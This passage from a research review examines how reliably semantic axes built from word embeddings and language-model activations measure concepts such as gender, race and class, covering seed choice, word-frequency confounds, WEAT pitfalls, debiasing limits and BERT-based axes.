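The first term on the right is the contrast that the pairs share, and the second is whatever is specific to each pair. When the poles lie close together, d̄ is short and the second term dominates. An axis between two similar groups or concepts is therefore likely to depend more on the exact seed words than an axis between two very different ones.

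Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated the study a year later in *[Re] Badder Seeds*. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description and correspondence with Antoniak. They confirmed that different seed lists for the same category give very different scores. They also found the negative link between similarity and explained variance in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* texts, but in the two sets of Goodreads reviews the link was almost absent or slightly positive. The figure of −0.67 therefore does not hold generally. The equation allows for such exceptions because explained variance depends on how scattered the seeds are within each set as well as on how far apart the sets lie. Coherence, however, fell as similarity rose in all four collections.

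Antoniak and Mimno had reported 546,828 different words in the Wikipedia text, while van der Togt and colleagues counted 228,318, which is much closer to the official figure. The difference remained unexplained, but the main results came out the same.

### When the pairing of seeds matters

*Bad Seeds* also reports that results can change dramatically when the same seed words are paired differently. This seems to threaten studies such as that of Kozlowski and colleagues, who took care to match each word with its antonym. In fact, pairing cannot affect an axis like theirs, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

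(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ) = (1/n) Σxᵢ − (1/n) Σyᵢ.

The right-hand side depends only on the average vector of each pole, so the axis is the same however a researcher pairs the words. Averaging all nine combinations of three words at each end, as Grand and colleagues do, therefore gives the same axis as matching those words into three pairs. This also applies to a difference in means over contrastive pairs of prompts in a language model.

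PCA does depend on the pairs. It finds the unit vector u that maximizes Σ(dᵢ · u)², and this sum changes with the pairs because each difference is squared separately. (Bolukbasi's version represents each pair as two half-differences pointing opposite ways from its midpoint, so the average difference is not subtracted first.) The invented vectors show the contrast between the two methods.

| | Rich–poor, affluent–destitute | Rich–destitute, affluent–poor |
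|---|---|---|
| Differences | (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, −0.8) | (0.2, −0.2) and (1, −1) |
| Average difference | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.6) |
| Reading of "opera" on the averaged axis | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 90% | 100% |

Swapping the partners doesn't change the average or the reading of "opera", but it raises explained variance from 90% to 100%. Antoniak and Mimno saw a similar rise in *New York Times* text. When they shuffled eight pairs of class words, such as "richest" and "poorest", from the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, the first component explained more variance. The invented example shows that such a rise need not mean a better axis.

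Here the first component also happens to point the same way under both pairings. In a real embedding, mismatched pairs can turn it away from the intended contrast. Subtracting "she" from "he" cancels what the two words share as pronouns, but subtracting "mother" from "he" mixes gender with the difference between pronouns and family words. Subtracting "she" from "father" introduces the same unwanted difference with the opposite sign. The two cancel in an average but add up in PCA, because squaring removes the sign.

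This may be what happened when Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs. With the original pairs, the first component had "she" and "her" near one end and "himself" and "his" at the other. After shuffling, "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were all at the same end. Van der Togt and colleagues also found "she" and "his" side by side at the top of their shuffled axis.

The finding that pairing matters is therefore correct for PCA but does not apply to axes built from averages, with some exceptions in practice. When a seed word was missing from a decade's text, Kozlowski and colleagues dropped its partner too, so the pairing determined which other word they lost. Pairing can also matter if a researcher scales every difference to length one before averaging, because this changes how much weight each pair gets. The choice of seed words affects both methods.

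### Retraining on the same text

Training an embedding starts from random numbers, so two runs on identical text produce somewhat different vectors. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, measured how much this affects gender scores. They used text from two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history, and from Wikipedia articles. On each text they trained 32 embeddings with word2vec and 32 with GloVe, a program that fits word vectors directly to a table of co-occurrences. Within each set of 32, the runs differed only in their random numbers. They scored words for gender with 23 word pairs, such as "he" and "she".

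The intraclass correlation between runs is close to 1 when every run produces the same pattern of scores and close to 0 when the runs have little in common. It was above 0.6 for most words and most gender pairs, which conventionally counts as moderate reliability or better. Among the 10,000 common English words tested, only 0.01% fell below 0.5 in the Wikipedia embeddings trained with word2vec. In the full vocabulary, which includes many rare words, the figure was 0.1%. Singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were more reliable than plural ones such as "boys" and "girls". The choice between word2vec and GloVe accounted for 18% of the variation in reliability between words, and the choice of text for only about 1%.

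The random starting values are thus a minor problem for common words. The formula that turns vectors into a score turned out to matter more. Du and colleagues compared three of them:

- The cosine rule subtracts a word's cosine with the female word from its cosine with the male word. It is the WEAT score with one word in each attribute list.
- The projection rule takes the dot product of the word's vector with the difference between the male and female words, scaled to length one. It does not scale the word's own vector, so a long vector gets a more extreme score.
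- The neighbour rule looks at the 100 words nearest to the target, and subtracts the share that lean female from the share that lean male.

Scores from the three rules had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92, so they broadly agreed about which words lean towards men and which towards women. Du and colleagues also applied a stricter test, checking whether each word's three scores changed in the same way when the gender pair changed, and found that they mostly did not. A finding about one word and one pair may therefore depend on a formula the researcher chose for convenience. If all vectors have length one, the cosine and projection rules give proportional scores for any one pair, so some of the disagreement must come from differences in vector length, which have no obvious connection with gender.

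The 23 gender pairs agreed with one another acceptably well, which seems to contradict *Bad Seeds*. Du and colleagues measured this agreement with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychology that shows how consistent a set of test questions is, and counted values of 0.7 or more as acceptable. But alpha rises with the number of questions. If all the questions vary equally and have an average correlation of r with one another, then for n questions

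α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 23 gender pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough to bring alpha to 0.7. The average over all 23 pairs can therefore be stable even if any two of them are barely correlated, but an average over only two or three pairs is much less stable. The two studies are compatible given how many seeds each measurement uses.

Alpha also varied with the training text. Du and colleagues tested groups of eight related words, including one group of mathematics words. In the science forum, the gender scores of the mathematics words were consistent with one another. In the history forum they were much less consistent, and the result depended heavily on the training program and the scoring rule. A word list that has worked in one body of text may need to be checked again in another.

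### How much text is behind each word

Word frequency matters because a word's vector is less reliable when the training text contains few examples of the word. In 2018, Antoniak and Mimno proposed measuring the effect of the training text by resampling. The researcher repeatedly draws documents at random from the collection, retrains the embedding, and takes the measurement again. The range of the results shows how far a conclusion depends on particular documents. *Bad Seeds* uses 20 embeddings for this purpose, and Kozlowski and colleagues split each decade's books into 20 parts for the same purpose.

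Resampling is slow for large collections, and it misses the uncertainty that comes from having few observations of a word. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rare word that writers use in the same way in many documents. The word looks stable because its uses are similar in every sample. A word that is very common in only a few documents looks unstable because many samples leave those documents out, even if the full text contains plenty of evidence about it.

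Their alternative, GloVe-V, needs only one trained embedding and its co-occurrence table. For each pair of words i and j that occur near each other, GloVe tries to make

wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ,

where Xᵢⱼ is the number of times they do so (weighted by how close together they are), wᵢ is the vector of word i, vⱼ is the vector of word j as a neighbour, and bᵢ and cⱼ are constants. Vallebueno and colleagues point out that if everything except wᵢ stays fixed, this is an ordinary weighted regression. The vector wᵢ plays the part of the regression coefficients, and standard statistics provides their uncertainty:

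Σᵢ = σᵢ² (Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

Here Σᵢ describes the uncertainty in the vector's entries jointly, σᵢ² measures how badly the model fits that word's co-occurrences, and f is the weight GloVe gives to each count. Each additional neighbour adds a term to the sum in brackets, and the formula inverts this sum, so more evidence reduces the uncertainty. A researcher can then use Σᵢ to calculate the uncertainty in a cosine, an axis reading or a WEAT effect size.

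Vallebueno and colleagues applied the method to a balanced collection of American fiction, non-fiction, magazines and newspapers from 1900 to 1999. They ranked healthcare occupations by closeness to "doctor" and could not statistically separate the top three (p = 0.10 for the difference between "surgeon" and "dentist", for example). They also ran three gender tests from the WEAT. The association of men with careers and women with family was significantly stronger than the association of men with mathematics and women with the arts. It was also stronger than the association of men with science and women with the arts, but not significantly so (p = 0.11).

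Surnames are a harder case because most are rare, so researchers often keep only the common ones, as Garg and colleagues did. In the same collection, Vallebueno and colleagues compared how close Asian and White surnames were to 20 words that describe people as outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". The more frequent the Asian surnames, the stronger the apparent prejudice. The most frequent ones included "Mao" and "Mohammed", which often refer to historical figures, so keeping only common surnames exaggerated the result. Vallebueno and colleagues found no significant trend when they measured the prejudice separately for each decade, and they advise checking Garg and colleagues' trends the same way. Attitudes may still have changed, because a single decade of text may contain too few Asian surnames to reveal a change.

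GloVe-V only works for words that have more distinct neighbours than the vectors have dimensions. In one *New York Times* collection, it could handle 36% of the vocabulary when the vectors had 300 dimensions and 96% when they had 50. It also treats the neighbour vectors and constants as known, and holds the documents and training settings fixed. It doesn't account for the choice of seed words, so an axis with a narrow GloVe-V interval can still move a long way when another researcher picks the seeds.

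### Choosing better seeds

A quick way to check seed words is to leave one out, build the axis from the rest, and see whether the missing word falls on the expected side. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) credits this idea to Lucy and colleagues. In the invented example, "affluent" passes easily, with a reading of +0.86 on an axis built from the other three words. "Rich" has a reading of only +0.02, barely on the rich side. The check can find a seed that doesn't fit the others, but it can't detect a flaw that all the seeds share.

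For race, where the colour words "black" and "white" work badly, *Anchoring race* (2026) compares several kinds of seed words in embeddings of American news, South African news and Wikipedia. Names worked well, but the results depended on which names were used. Axes contrasting sub-Saharan African names with European names were more stable than those from the other categories, carried over better from one embedding to another, and had the highest correlation with human ratings. American names carried over less well, possibly because of the surname overlap described in *Bad Seeds*, since an axis cannot separate two groups by names they share. However, an African–European axis may partly measure nationality or geography, and its stability does not rule this out.

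The method also assumes that an axis's two poles are mirror images. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions this assumption for race, because one group may serve as the unmarked norm. Writers may seldom name a group they take for granted, which would leave less evidence about that pole than about the other. Boutyline and Ethan Johnston have written a more general paper on estimating axes from word embeddings, *Forging Better Axes*, which was under revision for a sociology journal according to Boutyline's publication list (2025).

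### Adding human ratings

Erk and Apidianaki corrected the axis with human ratings instead of looking for better seeds. They used ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected for properties such as the size of animals and the wealth that clothes suggest. They fitted a direction along which the projections of the rated words match their ratings as closely as possible, apart from a change of scale. They also penalized directions that strayed from the seed axis, and treated the seed words as rated words with extreme scores.

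Ratings alone were not enough, because with about 50 rated words and 300 dimensions, many directions always fit the ratings perfectly. Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words, making them meaningless, and still got a perfect fit every time. A direction fitted this way captures nothing that applies to new words. The seeds help because they rule out most of these directions.

The researchers tested each axis on words they had not used to fit it, and measured the fraction of pairs it put in the same order as the human raters. Guessing gives about 0.5. These are some of the results for GloVe vectors.

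| Items and property | Seeds only | Ratings only | Seeds and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states by cost | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Animals by intelligence | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Clothes by wealth | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Animals by danger | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| First names by gender | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

On average, accuracy rose from 0.64 with seeds alone to 0.80 with seeds and ratings. It rose by 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of cases where seeds did worst, but by only 1.7 points in the fifth where they did best. For example, the seed axis for size ranked "ant" above "seal", and the combined axis moved "ant" down among the small animals, although still above "hamster". Adding ratings slightly lowered accuracy with GloVe vectors for the formality and complexity of words, where seeds already did fairly well.

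The average of 0.80 probably overstates the gain, because most of the pairs compare a new word with a word that the researchers had used to fit the axis, which gives the fitted axis an advantage that a seed axis lacks. An axis that put the fitted words in the right order but placed every new word in the middle would still get about three quarters of these comparisons right, because a new word that belongs near the top would correctly lie above the whole lower half.

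The study's squared errors are a better guide to what the axis learned about new words. Guessing the average rating every time would give an error of about 1. With GloVe vectors, the combined method had a typical error of 0.7, a moderate improvement. With activations from the language model BERT, the error was 2.0, worse than guessing the average, even though the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

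A newer method by Neu, Dillon and Erk builds axes from human ratings without seed words, and they have used it to study which verbs appear in which kinds of sentence. Once a researcher has fitted an axis to survey answers, agreement with those same answers is not evidence that the axis is valid, and only ratings of new words can test it. The raters' prejudices also become part of the axis. Erk and Apidianaki accept this for properties such as size and danger, because they want to predict human judgments, but they warn that social scientists who study bias cannot take crowd workers' ratings as the truth.

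## Does an axis measure the thing it is named after?

A reading can stay stable across new seed words and repeated retraining and still measure something other than the concept the axis is named after. The best-documented cause is word frequency.

### Rare names and unpleasant words

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether a city's tweets reflect its residents' racial attitudes, using 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Many areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so the researchers trained one shared word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from all areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the WEAT on every copy, using Caliskan and colleagues' names and pleasant and unpleasant words,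 and averaged the scores over five repetitions. A higher score means more apparent prejudice against Black people.

They then compared the scores with five other measures for the same areas, including average results on the Implicit Association Test and the level of residential segregation. The table gives standardized regression coefficients, which equal ordinary correlations when there are no controls.

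| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population only | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names only | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All the coefficients in the first two rows are statistically significant, but none of the five links remained significant when van Loon and colleagues controlled only for how often Black names appeared relative to White names. Many researchers would have considered the links robust because the standard controls cover poverty, education, population, density, rural households and region.

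They attribute this to word frequency. Word embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, and people use unpleasant words less often than pleasant ones. A rare name therefore tends to lie closer to unpleasant words, whatever people write about those who have it. Black names are rarer on Twitter in places where fewer Black people live, so the WEAT measured the most "prejudice" there.

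The negative signs support this explanation. Areas with higher WEAT scores had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation, which is the opposite of what a measure of prejudice should show. The positive link with implicit bias may partly reflect who took the test, because the implicit bias averages include both Black and White respondents.

The claim that name frequency explains all five links is slightly too strong. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 with the standard controls and stays at −0.12 with the control for name frequency, although it is significant only in the first case. A weak link may remain, but it would be far too weak to justify using the WEAT to rank cities by prejudice.

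### Gender bias in shuffled text

A regression can't fully separate the two explanations, because people in areas with few Black residents might also write about Black people differently. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia and trained embeddings on the result. Shuffling preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, so a valid gender measure should have shown no difference between words.

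The more frequent a word was, the more male it appeared, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned towards the female end in GloVe and slightly towards the male end in word2vec. This is probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million times. That imbalance is arguably a bias in itself, but a researcher can find it by counting two words, and it doesn't show whether writers associate a given occupation with men.

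Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, made a single seed word, "he", rarer in normal text by deleting random sentences that contained it, until it occurred about 10,000 times instead of nearly 12 million. The remaining sentences used "he" as before, so its associations should have stayed the same. In GloVe, however, "war" and "battle" then scored as more feminine than "hostess", and "lioness" as more masculine than "wrestler". In FastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of a word's spelling, all words scored as feminine once "he" was rare enough. Word2vec changed least, mainly in very frequent words. The researchers found similar patterns for "african" and "european" and for "rich" and "poor".

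These experiments used only one word at each end. A longer list of pairs might dilute the effect if the more frequent word is at one end in some pairs and at the other end in others. In many published axes, however, the more frequent word is mostly at the same end. Most of Kozlowski and colleagues' education pairs, for example, pair a word with its negation, which is usually rarer. The same is true of morality pairs such as "honest" and "dishonest". An axis built from such pairs could partly measure how common a word is.

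Researchers can choose seeds so that the two poles have similar average frequencies, or duplicate documents until they do. They can also do without an embedding and count. For a word w and two lists of seeds A and B, the count-based measure is

log [P(w|A) / P(w|B)],

where P(w|A) is the probability of finding w near a word from list A. In the shuffled text this measure showed no clear trend with frequency, although it leaned slightly towards male throughout. It has a cost, because it only registers words that actually appear near the seeds. If "glamorous" often occurs near "actress" but never near "she", a list without "actress" will miss the connection, whereas an embedding may pick it up.

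### How the WEAT can mislead

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, derived a related problem from the WEAT's formula. Suppose that a word w has exactly the same association with "man" as with "woman" in the training text. If the embedding reproduces the text's co-occurrences perfectly, the dot products w · man and w · woman are then equal. But the WEAT uses cosines, so it divides each dot product by the length of the seed's vector:

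cos(w, man) − cos(w, woman) = (1/|w|) × (w · man / |man| − w · woman / |woman|).

More frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a word w has a dot product of 2.4 with each of two seed words. If w has length 2 and the seeds have lengths 3 and 2, the cosines are 0.4 and 0.6. The WEAT then gives a difference of 0.2, even though the text contains none. This difference in cosines disappears only if the seeds are equally frequent or both dot products are zero. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" are fairly close to equally frequent in most texts, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

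In this example the rarer seed has the higher cosine, but in the shuffled Wikipedia frequent words were closer to the more frequent pronoun. Vector length therefore explains only part of the frequency effect.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that someone can get the result they want by choosing the attribute words. The WEAT rates "door" as significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they are "man" and "woman". The effect size has its maximum magnitude of 2 in both cases, although the differences in cosine similarity are only 0.021 and 0.071.

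The effect size and p-value are uninformative here because each target group contains one word. The WEAT divides the difference between the two words' scores by their standard deviation, which is half that difference, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. Two words can be split into groups in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues used longer lists, which makes such an extreme result much less likely. Even then, the p-value only indicates whether the two groups of target words differ in a given embedding. It doesn't account for how often the words occurred together in the text, and a handful of sentences can produce a chance association.

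Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA) as an alternative. For a single pair of seeds, RIPA is the projection rule from Du and colleagues' comparison. This rule does not divide by the length of each seed's vector. A word that has equal dot products with the two seeds scores zero, regardless of the seeds' frequencies. Under the same idealized assumptions, the score is proportional to log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)] for seeds x and y, the same kind of ratio as in the count-based measure.

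Ethayarajh and colleagues used ten gender pairs to compare word2vec vectors with the Wikipedia text they were trained on.

| Kind of word | Average strength of gender association in the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Randomly chosen common words | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The embedding left most words about as gendered as they were in the text but exaggerated the gender associations of the words that interest researchers most. "Nurse" went from −0.19 in the text to −1.05 in the embedding, where negative means female. The researchers attribute this to indirect similarity, in which two words move closer together because they share many neighbours, even if they seldom appear together. The exact values depend on two constants the researchers had to estimate, but the same constants apply to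 all three groups, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable.

Indirect associations are a main reason to prefer embeddings to counts, and a sociologist might welcome them. But because of them, a reading of −1.05 for "nurse" doesn't measure how much more often writers put the word near female words than near male ones.

### Where is the middle of an axis?

The way an axis is constructed doesn't guarantee that neutral words will lie at zero. *Whose Centre Holds?*, published in *Social Science Computer Review* in June 2026, tested this for race and found that neutral words lay nearer the white pole and that the method amplified one pole relative to the other. However, the human raters barely agreed on which words were neutral. This weakens the evidence for a shifted centre, but it also means that there may be no agreed neutral point to which a researcher could correct the axis.

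The FastText result is a more extreme example, since making "he" rare gave every word a feminine reading. In that embedding, a reading above zero doesn't show that a word is feminine. Comparing two words could still show which is more feminine if both readings shifted by the same amount. A researcher can check for a shift by comparing a word's reading with the average for words of similar frequency instead of with zero.

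Some concepts may not form a line. Arseniev-Koehler points out that opposites come in several kinds: "dead" and "alive" exclude each other, "ugly" and "beautiful" have degrees between them, and compass directions need two pairs of opposites. Gender is the standard test case for embedding axes and the one that works best, and she suggests that it may be unusually well suited to a two-ended scale. Morality may need several scales, such as care against harm and sanctity against degradation. A single morality axis cannot show this, because any word that moves towards "good" on it also moves away from "evil". A word such as "revenge", which may be close to both justice and cruelty, ends up somewhere in the middle.

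Two axes can also share a contrast that neither is named after. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Kurdi and colleagues of 20 social groups in 600 billion tokens of online text. A well-known theory of stereotypes predicts that a group's perceived warmth and competence will be unrelated or negatively related, but they were positively related in the embedding. The Implicit Association Test gave the same result, and Durrheim and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that embeddings capture implicit associations in the culture.

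A simpler possibility is that both axes mostly measure how positively people write about a group. One axis ran from "unfriendly" to "friendly" and the other from "dumb" to "smart", so each had a pleasant end and an unpleasant end. In that case, the two axes would agree whatever people think about warmth and competence. The agreement with the Implicit Association Test doesn't rule this out, because people's reaction times may depend on pleasantness too. A researcher could test this by checking whether the correlation remains after removing each group's reading on a general good–bad axis.

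### Gender information outside the gender axis

Bolukbasi and colleagues assumed that if an axis captures a word's gender association, removing the axis should remove the association. They subtracted from each supposedly neutral word its projection on the gender axis, which made all these words read zero on that axis. Zhao and colleagues changed GloVe's training to concentrate gender in one entry of each vector, which users could then delete.

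Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information was left. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original axis, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then clustered the altered vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time for Bolukbasi's method and 85.6% for Zhao's, compared with about 50% for guessing.

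They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time with Bolukbasi's vectors and 96.5% with Zhao's, compared with over 98% for the unaltered vectors.

The gender information remains because removing one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it's still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the axis can measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

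The program may have been sorting words by topic. The most male words included "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp", and the most female ones included "bra", "diets" and "breastfeeding", so a program that separated sport from clothes and childcare could sort many of them correctly. Discrimination could happen the same way in practice. A program that screens résumés could learn from other words which applicants are likely to be women, even if the word "she" never appears. The high figures depend on choosing the most gendered words and would probably be lower for a random sample.

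The result is compatible with a theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues, although it may seem to conflict with it. They proved that, under certain conditions, removing the differences between a set of word pairs is equivalent to training on text without bias, but the theorem covers only the pairs in the set. If "policewoman" minus "policeman" points in a different direction from "woman" minus "man", removing the second difference leaves part of the first.

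A reading near zero is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. If "nurse" lies far towards the female end of the axis, and word frequency doesn't explain the reading, the embedding contains a gender association. If "nurse" lies near zero, the embedding may lack the association or may store it in directions that the axis doesn't cover.

### Do readings predict what a system does?

Many software developers who used word embeddings in larger programs assumed that a biased embedding would make the program biased. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on hundreds of models.

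They made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They calculated each embedding's WEAT score, then built the embedding into a program and measured the program's bias. Some of the programs worked out which person a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a nurse who treats a farmer "because she was screaming", a biased program may wrongly decide that "she" is the nurse. The other programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and counted as biased if they detected attacks on some groups better than attacks on others.

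WEAT scores rose and fell with bias in applications in only a few of the experiments, though they should do so throughout if they predict that bias. For the pronoun programs, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with FastText. For one measure of English hate-speech detection, the correlation was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the training text, so the two cancelled out. In Spanish, bias against women did not correlate positively with WEAT scores under any condition.

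Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues anticipated that some methods change the WEAT score without changing which words are neighbours, so they chose two that do change the neighbours. Their result therefore does not simply repeat Gonen and Goldberg's finding.

A mismatch between the word lists and the tasks could explain part of the failure. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the words for the WEAT from the tests used on the programs. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. The difference makes sense because a pronoun program has to determine whether "she" goes with "farmer", which is almost exactly what a gender axis measures. A hate-speech program can rely on slurs and threats, and it learns from its own labelled examples how much weight to give every other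 word. Even for pronouns, the paper warns against replacing a direct test with the WEAT, which might underestimate the bias.

The evidence for more recent models is also mixed. According to a review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), researchers found weak or negligible links between a language model's internal bias and its behaviour when they trained the model further for a specific task, and stronger links when they only prompted it. One possible reason is that further training changes the model after researchers have measured its internal bias.

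### What word vectors leave out

Arseniev-Koehler traces the limits of word embeddings to assumptions they share with structural linguistics. This century-old school treats language as a system in which each word gets its meaning from its relations to the others.

One assumption is that relations between words are enough to capture what the words mean. An embedding can place "recession" near "money" and "finance", but people can also recognise a recession in a chart of share prices. Experience outside language changes which words seem related. For example, the nearest neighbours of "apple" include "pear" and "fruit" in ordinary word2vec, but "bite", "snack" and "chew" in a version that researchers also trained on sounds. But people learn many abstract words, such as "epistemic", mostly from other words, so an embedding may come closer to what they know about those. Value words such as "loyalty"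 and "fairness" are probably somewhere in between, since people learn them partly from being treated loyally or unfairly.

The method also assumes that a word has one meaning for everyone. An embedding gives "depression" a single vector, which blends the illness with the economic slump and combines the usage of all the writers in the collection. Arseniev-Koehler cites research showing that people understand "awesome" differently depending on their age, gender and neighbourhood. A measurement from the whole collection may therefore reflect an average that doesn't match any group's usage. Activations separate the two senses of "depression", but they still come from a model trained on a particular selection of writers.

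The last assumption is that researchers can treat language as unchanging. To track change over time, they usually train a separate embedding for each period, which requires a lot of text. If they instead keep training one embedding on newer text, a word that disappears for several years keeps its old vector, so its meaning appears not to have changed.

### When describing the text is enough

Defenders of embedding axes reply that many of these critics expect the method to do something it was never meant to do. Durrheim and colleagues argue that psychologists have usually used language to measure bias in individual minds, whereas embeddings measure bias in the language itself. They call this the "bias environment" in which people think and act. When they trained an embedding on South African newspaper articles about foreigners, the words nearest to "foreigners" concerned violence, xenophobia,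 legality and migration. Words such as "travel", "food" and "exotic" were not among them. Readers of those newspapers encounter these associations whether or not they come to share them.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider the WEAT a good descriptive measure for social science, and object only to using it to measure bias in models. The test was first used to show that text contains human-like associations, and they write that it came to be used as a predictor through "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

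The reply answers the objection about applications well. For example, a historian may want to know how a newspaper used the phrase "social equality". Durrheim and colleagues describe a study of this question by Rodman. He found that "social" and "equality" moved apart in *New York Times* articles between 1855 and 1955, as writers stopped using the phrase as a euphemism in discussions of segregation, and then moved closer again. Evidence about how readers or software behave could not refute this finding, because it is only about how journalists wrote.

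This reply does not solve the problem of frequency. The readings from the shuffled Wikipedia were wrong as descriptions of the text, because shuffling had removed the associations. Before relying on the reply, a researcher needs to show that the reading reflects the contexts of the words and not just how often they occur. A direct way to do this is to repeat the measurement on shuffled text, because a pattern that remains there can't be about culture.

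The reply also fails when the conclusion concerns people or systems outside the text. Van Loon and colleagues were testing whether tweets could stand in for the attitudes of a city's residents, which required evidence about the residents themselves. For software, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend measuring bias in the finished application, even when the research is about embeddings. They concede that this takes more work, but point out that a developer who relies on the WEAT instead must find the combination of word lists, embedding and task for which it predicts bias, and that also requires testing the application.

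## How is an axis built inside a language model?

A word embedding has one vector per word, but a language model with 28 layers produces 280 activations for a ten-token sentence, and a researcher could build an axis from any of them.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes how the layers revise each token's vector. In each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from other positions in the text, and a small network that works on each position separately adds its output. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a prediction of the next token.

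In most current language models, attention covers only the current word and those before it, so the activation for "bank" in "the bank of the river" cannot reflect "river". Older models such as BERT use the words on both sides.

### Axes from BERT

In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) tested whether axes built from BERT's activations separate the adjectives at their two poles. They took 723 pairs of opposed concepts from WordNet, a database of synonyms and antonyms, with about ten adjectives at each pole. For each adjective, they collected up to 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia.

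The choice of sentences matters because people use opposites in similar contexts. "She wore a beautiful dress" and "she wore an ugly dress" differ only in the adjective and its article, so BERT may give the two adjectives similar activations. Lucy and colleagues built one version of the axes from random sentences. For another, they hid the adjective, had BERT predict the missing word, and kept the sentences in which BERT gave the adjective's synonyms the highest probability. They also tried standardising the activations, which means subtracting each entry's average over many words and dividing by its standard deviation.

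They then ran the leave-one-out check described earlier. An axis counted as consistent if the omitted adjectives for both poles fell, on average, on the correct side. Three students also ranked how well each method's axes described groups of occupations.

| Vectors | Consistent axes (of 723) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 503 | 3.5 |
| BERT, random sentences | 393 | 3.6 |
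| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 468 | 2.6 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 436 | 3.3 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardised | 512 | 2.0 |

Without extra processing, BERT did worse than the older word vectors. Standardising may help because activations share a large common component, which can shift every reading on an axis in the same direction, so that one pole passes the check too easily and the other fails. Even the best BERT version had only nine more consistent axes than GloVe, although the students clearly preferred it. Both GloVe and BERT did poorly on directions such as east and west. BERT also did poorly at separating "lower-class" from "upper-class", the contrast that sociologists have studied most with word embeddings.

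Activations have the advantage that they can score a single mention of a word. Lucy and colleagues replaced the names of occupations with "person" in Wikipedia sentences to see whether the context alone would identify the occupation. The highest-scoring poles were much the same for every occupation, because the associations of "person" outweighed the context. Differences appeared only after the researchers compared each occupation's scores with the usual scores for "person". Some of these differences made sense, such as "calculable" for mathematicians. An activation's score therefore depends on both the word and its context, and the word can have the larger effect.

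### The same subtraction

To build an axis for a behaviour, researchers contrast whole texts instead of adjectives. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* used one pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and subtracted one activation from the other, much like a word axis with a single pair of seeds. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which many later papers cite under the name Rimsky.

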